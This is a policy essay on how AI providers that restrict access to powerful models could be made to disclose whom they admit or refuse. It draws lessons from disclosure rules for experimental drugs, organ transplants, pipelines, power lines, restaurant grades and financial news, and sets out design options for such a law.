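The rules for arms, pathogens and opioids exist mostly to keep dangerous goods from people who shouldn't have them. When goods are scarce, the usual worry is that a supplier will pass over someone with a good claim to them. The regional hospital group has faced this problem too. Its doctors ask drug companies for medicines that are still in testing, its surgeons wait for donated kidneys, and its boilers burn gas from a pipeline with limited capacity.

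A drug company can refuse the hospital group's patients for almost any reason, much as an AI provider can refuse the hospital group. But the organisations that allocate organs, or capacity on pipelines and power lines, have to treat applicants fairly, and disclosure helps others check whether they do.

### Unapproved medicines

Seriously ill patients who cannot join a clinical trial may ask a company for a drug it is still testing. This is known as expanded access, or compassionate use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, usually has to agree too. Persuading the company is harder than persuading the FDA, which approves 99% of the requests it gets, according to *Characterizing expanded access and compassionate use programs for experimental drugs*.

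In 2013 Andrea Sloan asked BioMarin for an experimental cancer drug. BioMarin refused, and Sloan died several months later. Representative Michael McCaul then introduced a bill in Sloan's name, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. The bill would have required companies that accepted requests for certain promising drugs to publish their policy on those requests, according to the *Andrea Sloan CURE Act Section-by-Section* from McCaul's office. Congress included a broader version in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016.

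The duty now starts when a drug enters the second phase of trials, or 15 days after the FDA puts it on one of several faster tracks. The U.S. Code lists what the company's policy must include:

- contact details
- the procedure for making a request
- the general criteria for evaluating requests
- how long the company expects to take to acknowledge a request
- a link to any entry for the drug's expanded access in the public register of clinical trials

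The Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the FDA's work, collects these policies in a public directory. The entry for Sagimet Biosciences, for example, gives an expected timeframe of 15 business days. But the act only requires a company to estimate when it will acknowledge a request, which may be long before it decides whether to grant it.

The act gives patients no right to the drug, and a company can revise its policy at any time. It can refuse every request, as long as it publishes that policy. BioMarin could therefore have complied with the act and still refused Sloan. A published policy might have saved Sloan some time, which matters to someone who is dying, but it would not have given her a way to challenge the decision.

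Many companies have not met even this light duty. Avalere Health's *Manufacturer's Compassionate Use Policies* reports that 19 of 100 companies had posted a policy in September 2016, before the act, and that the number more than doubled afterwards. *Investigational Drugs* (2019), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, covered a nonrepresentative sample of 29 manufacturers. According to the law firm Mintz (2019), 23 of them had posted policies, of which 19 were open to requests and four were not.

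A larger study, *Implementation of 21st Century Cures Act Expanded Access Policies Requirements* (2021), examined 423 companies with cancer-related drugs and found much lower compliance. Only 140 companies had a public policy, and only 44, about one in ten of all those examined, had a policy that contained everything the act lists. Companies with at least one approved drug were about twice as likely to have a policy as those with none.

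Clinical Trials Arena, a trade publication, later checked several hundred US companies and found that 51% appeared to comply fully and another 10% partly. Full compliance was 56% among publicly traded companies but 24% among private ones. The check relied on a directory and a keyword search of company websites, so it may have missed some policies. Because the samples differ so much, these studies don't show whether compliance has improved. In the last two, smaller or newer companies did worse. Alison Bateman-House, a bioethicist at New York University, told the publication that the FDA does not widely enforce the law.

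Poor compliance should be less of a problem for restricted AI models, because only a few companies offer them and an official could check all their policies in a day. The bigger problem is how little such a law would require. OpenAI's four broad factors for Daybreak would probably count as "general criteria". Anthropic already publishes more, and Google would only have to add a general description of its criteria. The law also wouldn't have prevented Anthropic from removing its section on appeals.

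The Cures Act also does not require companies to report whom they supplied or refused. That omission matters less for medicines than it would for AI, because a drug company seldom has a commercial reason to favor one dying patient over another.

### Donated organs

Favouritism was a concern in organ allocation from the start. The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 banned the sale of organs and created a national network to allocate them. In 1985 *The Pittsburgh Press* reported that a local hospital had given kidneys to foreign patients ahead of waiting Americans. The network now publishes its allocation rules, and a computer ranks the candidates for each organ. For a kidney, the ranking depends partly on how long patients have waited, how well the organ matches them and how far away their hospital is.

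Hospitals have sometimes manipulated the ranking. In the 1990s liver patients moved up the list if they were in intensive care. In 2003 the University of Illinois agreed to pay $2 million to settle claims that its Chicago hospital had exaggerated patients' conditions to get them livers sooner. By then the network had switched to a score based mainly on blood tests, which are harder to manipulate. AI providers have no similarly objective measure of how much an organisation matters to everyone else's security.

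The organisations that collect organs can also depart from the ranking, for instance when a kidney might otherwise go to waste. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that they had skipped patients in nearly 20% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, several times the rate a few years earlier. Reporters could count these cases because the network records the ranked list for each organ and which patients were skipped. If the network had published only its rules, outsiders might have assumed that everyone was following them.

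Every six months, a federal registry also publishes results for each transplant centre, such as how many patients are alive a year after surgery, compared with the number expected for similar patients. These survival figures cover only patients who got an organ, so they can miss serious failures. In November 2005 the University of California, Irvine closed its liver programme after the *Los Angeles Times* found that more than 30 patients had died on its waiting list in about two years, while the hospital turned down livers that surgeons elsewhere transplanted successfully. The registry now also reports how often each centre accepts the organs it is offered.

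Published results also give a centre a reason to avoid patients who are likely to do badly. Schold and colleagues (2013) compared 203 American kidney centres, 46 of which had significantly worse survival than expected. Those 46 later performed an average of about 22 fewer transplants each, while the others performed about eight more. The weaker centres also cut back on kidneys that had spent a long time in cold storage. Dolgin and colleagues (2016) found that after 2007, hospitals removed more liver patients from the waiting list because they were too sick.

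Some of this caution may have been unnecessary. Snyder and colleagues (2016) found that centres using riskier kidneys did not get worse evaluations as a result, since the registry adjusts for risk.

It is also hard to blame publication alone for transplant centres' caution about risky patients. Centres' results were already public in 2007, when Medicare, the federal insurer that pays for many kidney transplants, began using survival rates to decide whether centres could keep their funding. Fear of closure gave centres a much stronger reason to avoid these patients than fear of a bad report. In 2019 Medicare dropped the survival test for renewing a centre's approval, partly out of concern that it made centres too cautious.

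AI providers could respond similarly if a law required publication of how many of their recipients had leaked or misused a model. A provider could most easily improve its figures by refusing hospitals with only two security staff.

### Gas pipelines

In the 1980s some American pipeline companies carried gas for others and also had affiliates that sold gas, so they could give those affiliates the best space in the pipe. In 1988 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) banned interstate pipelines from unduly favouring these affiliates. FERC's *Standards of Conduct for Transmission Providers* (2008) recounts that an appeals court upheld the ban in 1992, citing abuses in the record. The same court later rejected FERC's attempt to extend the rules to a wider group of gas affiliates, because the record contained no evidence that those affiliates had abused their position.

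eCFR's *Reporting requirements for interstate pipelines*, in the online edition of US federal regulations, requires each pipeline to publish an index of customers every quarter. The index covers firm capacity, which is space reserved under contract. It names each customer and gives the contract's dates, the maximum quantity, the points where gas enters and leaves, and whether the customer is an affiliate. These are four entries from Enable Mississippi River Transmission's *MRT Index of Customers* (2026), for the quarter that began on 1 October. A dekatherm is a unit of energy equal to a million British thermal units.

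| Customer | Maximum per day (dekatherms) | Contract dates | Affiliate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of Bismarck, Missouri | 62 | November 1993 to July 2030 | No |
| United States Steel | 46,728 | May 2002 to July 2031 | No |
| Spire Missouri | 379,540 | August 2018 to April 2030 | No |
| Enable Gas Transmission | 395,033 | May 2004 to March 2027 | Yes |

Anyone can add up the entries in the index and see that the affiliate, Enable Gas Transmission, has three transportation contracts that make up about 31% of the daily quantities. That doesn't prove favouritism, since the affiliate may have needed the space and paid the normal price. But a company that could not get space would know what to ask about, and it could look up earlier quarters in FERC's online archive.

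By the time a customer first schedules gas under a contract, the pipeline must also post the rate, the maximum it could have charged, and any special terms. One posting by Energy Transfer shows that DCP South Central Texas pays a reservation rate of about $1.66 when the maximum is $3.70, and that it can extend its agreement three times by five years each. Other customers can use this information when they negotiate. AI providers publish list prices but not discounts like DCP's.

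The gas industry sometimes discloses less. In Texas, pipelines file some contracts with a state regulator. One filing, the Railroad Commission of Texas' *GSD* (2026), gives a transport rate of two cents per million British thermal units but marks the customer's name as confidential. A reader can compare the rate with others but can't tell whether the customer is a friend of the pipeline's owner.

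### Power lines

The index of customers leaves out companies that asked for space and were refused, but the rules for electricity transmission cover refusals. A utility that owns power lines may also sell electricity, so it has the same reason to favour its own business. FERC's *Open Access Same-Time Information System* (1996) required these utilities to post their available capacity online, where all customers could see it at the same time.

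eCFR's *Open Access Same-Time Information Systems* sets out how this works:

1. The utility posts how much capacity is available on each route. If the figure for a congested route stays at zero for six months, the utility must explain why.
2. A customer makes its request through the same system. The utility generally has to post the request before answering it, along with the time it arrived and its place in any queue.
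3. The utility posts the result. If it refuses, it must give the customer a reason and keep the supporting evidence for five years.
4. Each month the utility publishes how many requests it accepted and refused, with separate figures for its affiliates and everyone else.

A utility that offers a discount must announce it to all potential customers through the system. It must also report how long it takes to study requests. If more than 20% of its studies for outsiders take over 60 days for two quarters in a row, it must start publishing how many staff work on them, which lets customers see whether a staff shortage is causing the delay.

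The monthly count would be easy to adapt to AI. Suppose a provider refused 40 of 50 security vendors with no connection to it, but only one of ten in which its investors had a stake. Those four numbers would not identify any vendor or help a thief, but they would give a regulator good reason to look at the applications, which might show that the vendors with connections were better qualified.

Utilities and pipelines do not have to disclose every favour they do a customer. FERC, the US energy regulator, distinguishes waivers, which excuse a customer from something the company's published terms require, from discretion, which is a judgement the terms allow. In 2008 FERC decided that companies needed to post only waivers for their own affiliates, because pipelines make discretionary decisions constantly and recording them all would be a heavy burden. The rules on what power line operators must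 post online still mention a log of discretionary decisions, but the provision they refer to no longer exists.

Companies must post such a waiver within one business day and keep a log for five years. *Posting of Waivers* (2025) is only a single page, on which a company states that it has granted its affiliates no waivers. This is useful, but the affiliates could still have benefited from judgement calls that nobody has to report.

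Disclosure here supports a separate duty to treat customers fairly. Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Conduct* (2022) requires pipelines and utilities to handle similar requests in the same way and in the same amount of time. The employees who decide on requests must work independently of those who sell gas or electricity. If they improperly pass inside information about the network to the sales staff, the company must immediately publish it. If the information includes sensitive details about critical infrastructure, the company publishes only a notice that the disclosure happened. An AI law could make the same exception for details of unrepaired software flaws.

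### How far an AI provider resembles a pipeline

The comparison is imperfect because AI applicants can have more choice of supplier. Bismarck probably can't get another pipeline built for 62 dekatherms a day, but a hospital group that Anthropic refuses can apply to OpenAI or Google. Competition gives AI providers some reason to treat applicants well, and it weakens the case for regulating their prices or making them serve everyone. Competition would protect the hospital group less if only one provider had a sufficiently capable model, or if US officials kept the group off every provider's list.

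A pipeline also has a physical limit that engineers can measure. An AI provider's limit depends partly on computing power, and the provider can buy more or shift some from training new models to serving customers. If it turns applicants away for lack of computing power, it could publish the length of the queue and the average wait, much as a utility does. But it may have plenty of computing power and refuse the hospital group because it doesn't trust the group's security. In that case there is no shortage to measure, and adding computers wouldn't help.

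For AI, the most important decisions are the judgement calls that FERC lets pipelines leave unrecorded. FERC can do this because it has already approved the terms that allow those calls, and has found that much of the remaining information appears in other filings. Nobody has approved an AI provider's terms, and providers do not publish comparable records. A law that copied the pipeline rules would miss the decisions where favouritism would be easiest to hide. AI providers already vet applicants one by one, so recording these decisions should also be easier for them than for pipelines.

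Pipelines can name their customers without much risk because gas is not an attractive target for spies. The index is therefore weak evidence that AI providers could safely publish the names of their recipients, but better evidence that large companies can tolerate competitors knowing what they buy, from whom and for how long.

The closest similarity is the conflict of interest. Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security, and also decides which other security vendors may build products with Mythos. Pipeline companies that also sold gas had much the same conflict in the 1980s. The pipeline rules suggest practical safeguards, such as marking affiliates in the records, reporting their refusals separately, and keeping the staff who review applications apart from the sales team.

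An AI law could not simply borrow the pipeline rules' definition of an affiliate. That definition depends on control, which is presumed from a 10% voting interest. It could miss an investor with non-voting shares or a cloud company that supplies most of the provider's computing power.

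## What studies of mandatory disclosure have measured

Researchers have measured what happened after governments made restaurants, hospitals, concrete producers and listed companies disclose more. Behaviour usually changed, but not always in the way legislators wanted. Publishing surgeons' results made some heart patients worse off, and publishing concrete prices probably made concrete more expensive.

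### Restaurant grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, county inspectors, who already inspected restaurants, began giving each one a card with a letter grade. By the end of 1998 most restaurants had to display the card in the window.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records, sales tax data and hospital admissions from 1996 to 1998. Their main sample was 13,544 restaurants, or 57% of those in the county. They found three effects:

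- The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%.
- An A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Before the cards, a restaurant's score had made no difference to its revenue.
- Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

The fall in illness mattered most, because scores can also rise if inspectors become more lenient. It persuaded many people, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted restaurant grades since the study came out. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates it identified.

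Ho and colleagues then showed that the finding was probably wrong. They extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added decades of reported illnesses. A huge salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by one egg ranch, had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s, and cases were already falling when Los Angeles introduced grade cards in 1998. Orange County had no restaurant grades, but its salmonella rate fell by 41% that year, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. When they applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, as if those had also introduced grades in 1998, they found almost the same apparent effect. When they used those counties as the comparison group, the improvement in Los Angeles disappeared.

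In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved restaurants nearby. This seems unlikely to be the main explanation, because the cards would have had to help Orange County about twice as much as Los Angeles County, which introduced them. Ho and colleagues also tested for spillovers and found none that were significant.

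Nobody in this exchange overturned the findings on scores and revenue, and there is separate evidence that customers respond to grades. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp in San Francisco reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced intentions to buy by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to get a second alert.

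Restaurant hygiene scores can improve more than hygiene does. The Transparency Policy Project mentions research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by New York inspectors. An AI provider that had to publish how many hospitals it served could also inflate that figure by counting hospitals that only use the model indirectly, through a product such as Claude Security.

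### Heart surgery report cards

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass operations in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were. But surgeons can notice things about a patient that the state's data leave out, and can improve their published death rates by turning away patients who are likely to die.

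Early studies looked only at patients who had bypass surgery, and found that fewer of them were dying. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, also looked at patients who might have needed the surgery. They used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 for about 970,000 elderly bypass patients and 1.77 million elderly heart attack patients, and compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere. The heart attack patients were a useful check because hospitals can't easily choose who arrives with a heart attack.

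After the report cards, the patients who had bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania were about 4% to 5% less ill, relative to other states, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Heart attack patients did not become less ill, so surgeons had apparently become more selective about whom they operated on. The number of bypass operations rose, but only among healthier patients. Among sicker heart attack patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, on a base of 9.4%. The evidence on deaths was mixed.

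The report cards also did some good, since teaching hospitals began treating a larger share of the sickest patients. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that patients were worse off overall, at least in the short run. Their data covered at most the first four years of the programmes, and hospitals may have improved their care later. Their results also depend on nothing else having changed cardiac care in those two states at the same time, though the harm to sicker patients also appeared in a comparison with three neighbouring states.

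When Dranove and colleagues repeated the earlier approach and counted only patients who had the operation, the death rate seemed to fall by about one percentage point. A model provider's published results could mislead in the same way, because the provider could raise a total such as the number of flaws Glasswing partners found by admitting organisations with large security teams. Readers would need to know who applied as well as what the successful applicants achieved, just as a transplant centre's survival figures are more informative alongside the share of organs it accepts.

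### Danish concrete

In October 1993 Denmark's competition authority decided to publish what individual producers charged for ready-mixed concrete. Producers had public list prices but gave most customers secret discounts, which averaged 25% to 31%. The authority hoped builders would shop around and push prices down.

Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, studied the published prices of two grades of concrete from 18 production sites in three regions. Average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, while general inflation was 1% to 2%. The rise was sharpest around Aarhus, where prices at four sites increased by 20% to 25% between April and July 1994. Prices at those sites had previously differed from the average by up to 30%, but afterwards were within about 4% of it.

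Secret discounts had probably been keeping prices down. A producer that offers a builder a secret discount may win the order before its rivals find out. Once the authority published the discounts, rivals could match them, so producers had little to gain by offering them. Concrete also sets within hours, so builders had only a few nearby producers to choose from.

Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations. Construction was recovering from a recession, but producers had plenty of spare capacity, and cement had become cheaper. The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. The authority had some earlier prices but would not share them, and nobody had published prices for other regions. The authority seems to have reached a conclusion similar to the study's, since it stopped publishing in 1996. Albaek and colleagues also cite two studies that found American rail freight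 rates for grain rose after Congress made railways disclose the terms of individual contracts.

The market for restricted AI models is at least as concentrated, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the main sellers. If each had to publish what every bank paid, they could stop competing on discounts without speaking to one another. Avoiding competition this way would be harder for them than for the concrete producers, because AI models differ in quality and new versions appear every few months. American gas pipelines publish what individual customers pay, but their rates are also capped, which gives customers some protection if discounts disappear.

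The Danish authority published its figures with a delay of about three months, and prices still rose, so a short delay would not remove the danger. This is a good reason to keep individual discounts confidential, but much weaker evidence against publishing the criteria for access, which contain no price information.

### Early access to financial news

The closest precedent for giving an AI model to a chosen few is companies telling selected analysts and investors important news first, a practice that Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD) restricted in 2000. The rule goes further than a duty to disclose who received early access, because it requires companies to give everyone the news itself.

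Kitchens, Parham and Yung (2024), in *Is news really news?*, compared share prices on days with and without public news to test whether the rule worked. Before the rule, individual shares moved almost as independently of the wider market on days without news as on days with it, which suggests some people were trading on news the public had not yet heard. Afterwards, shares followed the market more closely on days without news, and the gap between the two kinds of day grew fivefold. The same change occurred in the European Union when similar rules began in 2005, but not in Japan or Australia, which had no such rules during the study. This is strong evidence because the change followed the rules at two different dates. But the study infers private tips from prices and cannot observe them directly.

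Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson (2013), in *Regulation FD*, reviewed research on the rule and found that less information was available about small and high-technology companies afterwards, although the average company did not become harder for investors to understand. Gomes, Gorton and Madureira partly blamed the rule for a fall in the number of analysts following small companies. They estimated that this fall cost those companies about 1.4 percentage points a year, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. If a disclosure duty for AI access also hurt small organisations most, it would harm those already least likely to have access.

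Private meetings between managers and investors remained legal as long as managers revealed nothing important. Solomon and Soltes (2015), in *What Are We Meeting For?*, obtained one company's records of more than 900 such meetings with 340 institutional investors over six years. When investors who had met managers increased their holdings by an unusually large amount (one standard deviation), the company's shares returned 4.2% more in the following month. The same investors' trades did not predict returns in quarters when they had no meeting.

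Only hedge funds clearly benefited from the meetings. They may have combined small details the company was allowed to share with what they already knew, much as a bank with a large security team can do more with an AI model than a rural hospital can. But the study covers a single company, and investors may have asked for meetings when they already had good information. The results were similar for meetings at conferences, where investors had less control over the timing, so that explanation is less likely but still possible.

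The company tried to accept every meeting request, but managers decided whether an investor came immediately or several months later. A list of everyone they met would have looked fair, which is another reason for any register of AI access to include dates.

Companies can also give different investors different answers. *Reg FD's Dilemma* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) summarises research in which two groups of professional investors asked the same questions and one group received preferential information. Companies do not have to give the public or regulators records of private meetings with investors, and Solomon and Soltes counted only five enforcement actions over such meetings between 2000 and 2010. Fear of enforcement still seems to limit private disclosure, since Ali and colleagues detected more of it after the Securities and Exchange Commission's court defeat in 2005. The extra disclosure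 probably included both information the rule allowed and information it did not.

### When disclosure works

Fung, Graham and Weil argue in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that disclosure works when people understand the information and act on it, and the organisation that disclosed it notices and responds. Restaurant grades fit this account well. A diner sees a B in the window and eats elsewhere, and the owner cleans the kitchen after losing the customer.

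Restaurant grades were their leading example, and Ho and colleagues point out that the case for grades rested entirely on evidence from Los Angeles. The chain still seems to have partly worked there, since customers and restaurants both responded. But the reanalysis suggests that disclosure can complete all three steps without achieving its purpose, which here was to reduce illness.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider, two American law professors, are much more pessimistic and called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure". They argue that people face far too many disclosures, that these are often long and hard to understand, and that most people would rather not study them. Legislators keep adding more because a disclosure rule looks cheap and is easier to pass than a rule that would solve the problem directly. Some of the evidence supports them. A study of nursing home ratings that Ho and colleagues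 cite found that patients chose better homes, but the effect was minimal.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism applies best to ordinary consumers, such as someone clicking through the terms of a phone app. The people most likely to use information about AI access are professionals with a specific question. A large bank can pay a lawyer to read three providers' rules. But a hospital with two security staff is closer to the ordinary consumer, especially if the rules change every few months.

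The table applies the three steps to each kind of disclosure about access.

| What the provider discloses | Likely user | What the user could do | Why the provider might respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A hospital's security manager | Meet a missing requirement before applying | It receives fewer hopeless applications |
| Procedure and waiting times | A testing firm with a contract about to start | Apply to the fastest provider | It loses a customer |
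| Totals by sector, including refusals | Congressional staff | Propose funding for a sector that has been left out | Congress could pay for access or regulate it |
| Names of recipients | A journalist | Compare the names with a list of investors | It fears bad publicity |
| Conditions of use | A small bank that relies on a partner's warnings | Ask a legislator to object to a secrecy clause | It fears political pressure |
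| Results, including false alarms | A hospital deciding whether to apply | Judge whether its staff could cope with the work | It wants recipients to find the model useful |
| Confidential register | A competition regulator | Compare how long investors and other applicants waited | It could face an investigation |

**Understanding the information.** A hospital can understand a rule that staff must log in with more than a password, but it would learn much less from OpenAI's factor about strengthening cybersecurity more widely. A regulator could also misread a register that named a programme, such as Daybreak, without giving the tier.

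The hospital can act on what is disclosed by improving its security or applying elsewhere, but it may have nowhere else to apply if the other providers' models are weaker or their rules are similar. The journalist can publish a story but can't make the provider admit anyone. A regulator can do more, but only if a law prohibits the favouritism it finds. Without such a law, it might have no power to act even if it knows which investor was given access ahead of others.

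Getting the provider to respond is probably the weakest step for AI access. A restaurant owner notices when diners leave, but a provider with more applicants than it can handle loses nothing when one hospital gives up. While access to a model is scarce, publishing criteria will help applicants prepare but will put little pressure on the provider to treat them well. That pressure would have to come from a regulator, a legislature or bad publicity. If several providers offered equally good models and had room for more users, applicants could exert some of it themselves.

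### Measuring the effects of AI transparency laws

California's SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, and New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. Any measurement of their effects would cover an even shorter period than the heart surgery study did. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard, tracks how much AI companies publish, but a higher score does not show that the published information improved anyone's decisions.

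Researchers will also have trouble finding a comparison group. *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, a survey of research on company reporting, lists establishing cause and effect among the main difficulties in studying such rules. This is harder for frontier AI because there are so few companies, and the leading American ones all fall under the same California law. They also tend to publish one set of documents for the whole world. Researchers could not simply compare a provider in California with one in Texas, as Dranove and colleagues compared hospitals in different states.

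Researchers could compare each provider with its own past, but they would need records from before a duty began. The Danish study lacked such records, and outsiders still lack figures on applications and waiting times for restricted models. Even with those figures, a rise in the number of hospitals admitted might be due not to disclosure but to the provider buying more computers or releasing a safer model. If a duty applied to some access tiers before others, researchers could partly avoid this problem by comparing waiting times across tiers at the same provider in the same month.

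## How a disclosure obligation could be designed

Legislators who want a duty to disclose access have to decide who reports, what triggers the duty, what the report contains and who reads it. They also have to decide when the report is due, what can stay secret, who checks it, what a refused applicant can do and what penalties apply. The published proposals address some of these questions, but mostly from the point of view of AI developers or the public, with little attention to the organisations that apply for access.

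### Published proposals

The most complete proposal comes from De Mooy (2026), an AI policy consultant, in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. De Mooy wants the US government to publish the criteria for early access, give developers written reasons when it restricts a model, let them appeal to a different authority, and publish yearly statistics. The tests could stay classified. Export-control rules have for decades combined public thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, with secret methods of assessment. However, De Mooy's statistics would count the models that officials reviewed, not the organisations that asked to use them, and only developers could appeal, so a hospital could not challenge a refusal.

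*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register of decisions. An AI company would record each important decision before acting on it, noting who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse it. A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary naming the person responsible. Companies could start doing this voluntarily, and contracts and laws would follow later.

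The register is mainly for decisions such as releasing a model or letting an AI agent keep running, but a company could record a decision to admit 50 partners in the same way. Naming a senior manager for each of several hundred applications would be excessive, so a company could name one person for the whole programme and another whenever it made an exception to its own rules. Three of the paper's authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they could gain if companies adopted the idea.

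Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, focuses more on getting models to defenders. It calls for a federal task force to identify agencies and infrastructure operators that need the models. Officials would then negotiate access agreements with developers. The plan contains no disclosure duty, but officials could write one into the agreements without waiting for Congress. If they negotiated access for 300 hospitals, for example, they could require the developer to report how many had received it and when.

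People also disagree about who should write the criteria. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would give the job to national AI safety institutes or an international standards body. A model would go into the strictest tier required by any one of its capability, autonomy, field of use or safety record. The tier would determine how tightly to restrict the model, but someone would still have to choose between two hospitals that both met the conditions for access.

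Some critics of Project Glasswing want an independent body, answerable to elected politicians, to set the criteria for choosing recipients as well. Even a simple rule such as "credible defenders first" requires political judgement. An American provider might prioritise companies that serve American consumers, while someone in Kenya might prioritise their own government's cybersecurity agency. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, would rather develop shared best practices through public debate, as the security industry did for reporting software flaws.

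Either process could be slow, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their rules within months. Lawmakers could first require providers to publish whatever criteria they use now, and decide later who should write them.

From the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a drafter could borrow rules on audits, redactions and penalties.

| Proposal | Who discloses | What they disclose about access | Who checks | What a refused applicant gets |
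|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Mooy | The government | Criteria for early access | An inspector general or Congress, if reports stop | No appeal |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | AI companies first, then governments and others | Who decided, whether anyone objected, what happened | An independent supervisor | Nothing specific |
| Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | Possibly access, through a government agreement |
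| *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* | An independent body | Criteria and conditions for each tier | The same body | Nothing specific |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers | General restrictions on a model | Outside auditors | Nothing |

### Who reports, and when the duty starts

It makes sense for the duty to bind both providers and the government, since partner lists have reportedly needed government approval, as Constantin wrote in July. If only providers were bound, officials could remove an organisation from a partner list without recording why. A duty on the government alone would miss decisions like Anthropic's choice of the first Glasswing partners. With both bound, the provider would record whom it proposed and the agency would record whom it cleared. An investigator could then tell whether the hospital group lacked access because the provider never proposed it or because an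 official removed it.

The duty should also cover informal pressure, which the five senators asked about in August. The simplest way is to require the provider to log any request from an official to add, drop or delay a recipient, even one made by telephone. But an official might hesitate to pass on a sensitive warning about an applicant if the provider has to record it.

A disclosure duty could apply once a model reaches a certain capability, when its release is restricted, or when the provider uses it internally. A duty that starts only with restricted release gives providers a reason to keep models in-house, and one that depends on capability tests gives them a reason to test less. A threshold based on training compute avoids the second problem, but De Mooy considers compute a tool for screening models, not a definition of risk. A developer can keep a training run just under the threshold,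 better methods get more capability from the same compute, and cheap additional training can make a finished model much more capable. A small model that specialises in hacking might never reach the threshold.

One workable combination would use computing power as the default test for which models are covered, and let the regulator add smaller models if it published its reasons. The duty would start for each covered model when staff began using it for real work or when the first selected outsider got access, whichever came first. A provider that offered the model to everyone on equal terms would file a single line confirming this.

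Other proposals already cover internal use. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation called for companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would have large developers send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers could easily include in that summary the number of staff with access to the models.

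### What the record contains, and who reads it

Published criteria are easier to understand if the provider also explains what the programme is for. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends that developers set a goal before they select defenders. If the goal is to protect patient records, the best recipient may be the company that makes the records software. A hospital that knew this would more easily understand why it was refused access.

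A confidential register needs enough detail to compare applicants with one another. This is an invented entry for the hospital group:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Applicant | A group of 12 regional hospitals |
| Connection with the provider | Pays for its ordinary models; owns no shares |
| Dates | Applied on 3 March; refused on 24 March |
| Access requested | A model with fewer safeguards, to test the group's own systems |
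| Reason | Did not meet criterion 4: nobody on duty at night to respond to a stolen login |
| Who decided | The provider, without any request from an official |
| Terms | None. A successful applicant's entry would give the tier, price, special conditions and end date |

The entry for connections should include investors without voting rights and companies that supply the provider's computing power. The end date matters because access can lapse without anyone deciding to withdraw it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found that none of the research programmes it examined offers long-term access that renews automatically.

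A provider could also report what happened after it admitted people. Lavinda recommends that academic programmes report how many recipients start using the model, how long that takes, whether their institutions have cleared the use and whether they are still using it after, say, 90 days. Programmes would also state who is responsible for added users and restricted data. Without these figures, a provider might report that it had admitted 40 hospitals when only 15 had ever run the model. The provider could get the figures on use from its own logs, but it would have to ask the hospitals about clearance, which is more work for both.

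The public needs the criteria and totals, and each applicant needs its own result. Choosing who should read the full register is harder. The FRONTIER Act would send reports to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department, the department that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A Senate bill would instead have the Federal Trade Commission enforce its disclosure rules, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. One of the bill's sponsors is Christopher Coons, who also signed the August letter. The commission has experience investigating unfair competition, so it would be a more natural choice if favouritism is the main concern.

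The officials who ask for a restriction shouldn't be the only ones who can check how it works. A congressional committee or state attorneys general could also have access to the register. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive some confidential reports. Because each extra copy of the register adds a risk of theft, the committee or attorneys general could inspect it at the regulator's office instead of keeping a copy.

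### How soon, and what can stay secret

Applicants need the criteria before they apply. The regulator needs new entries within days because some restrictions are brief, such as the limited release of GPT-5.6, which De Mooy puts at two weeks. Public totals can wait until the end of the quarter. If a law also required names, it could delay publishing them until they were less useful to thieves and competitors.

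The FRONTIER Act lets a developer postpone publishing its transparency report if it deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons. The developer sends the report to the Commerce Department instead, and has to publish it only when it deploys the model without those obligations. A developer that made every recipient sign a confidentiality agreement might therefore never have to publish. Limiting the postponement to six months, with a new application for each extension, would prevent this.

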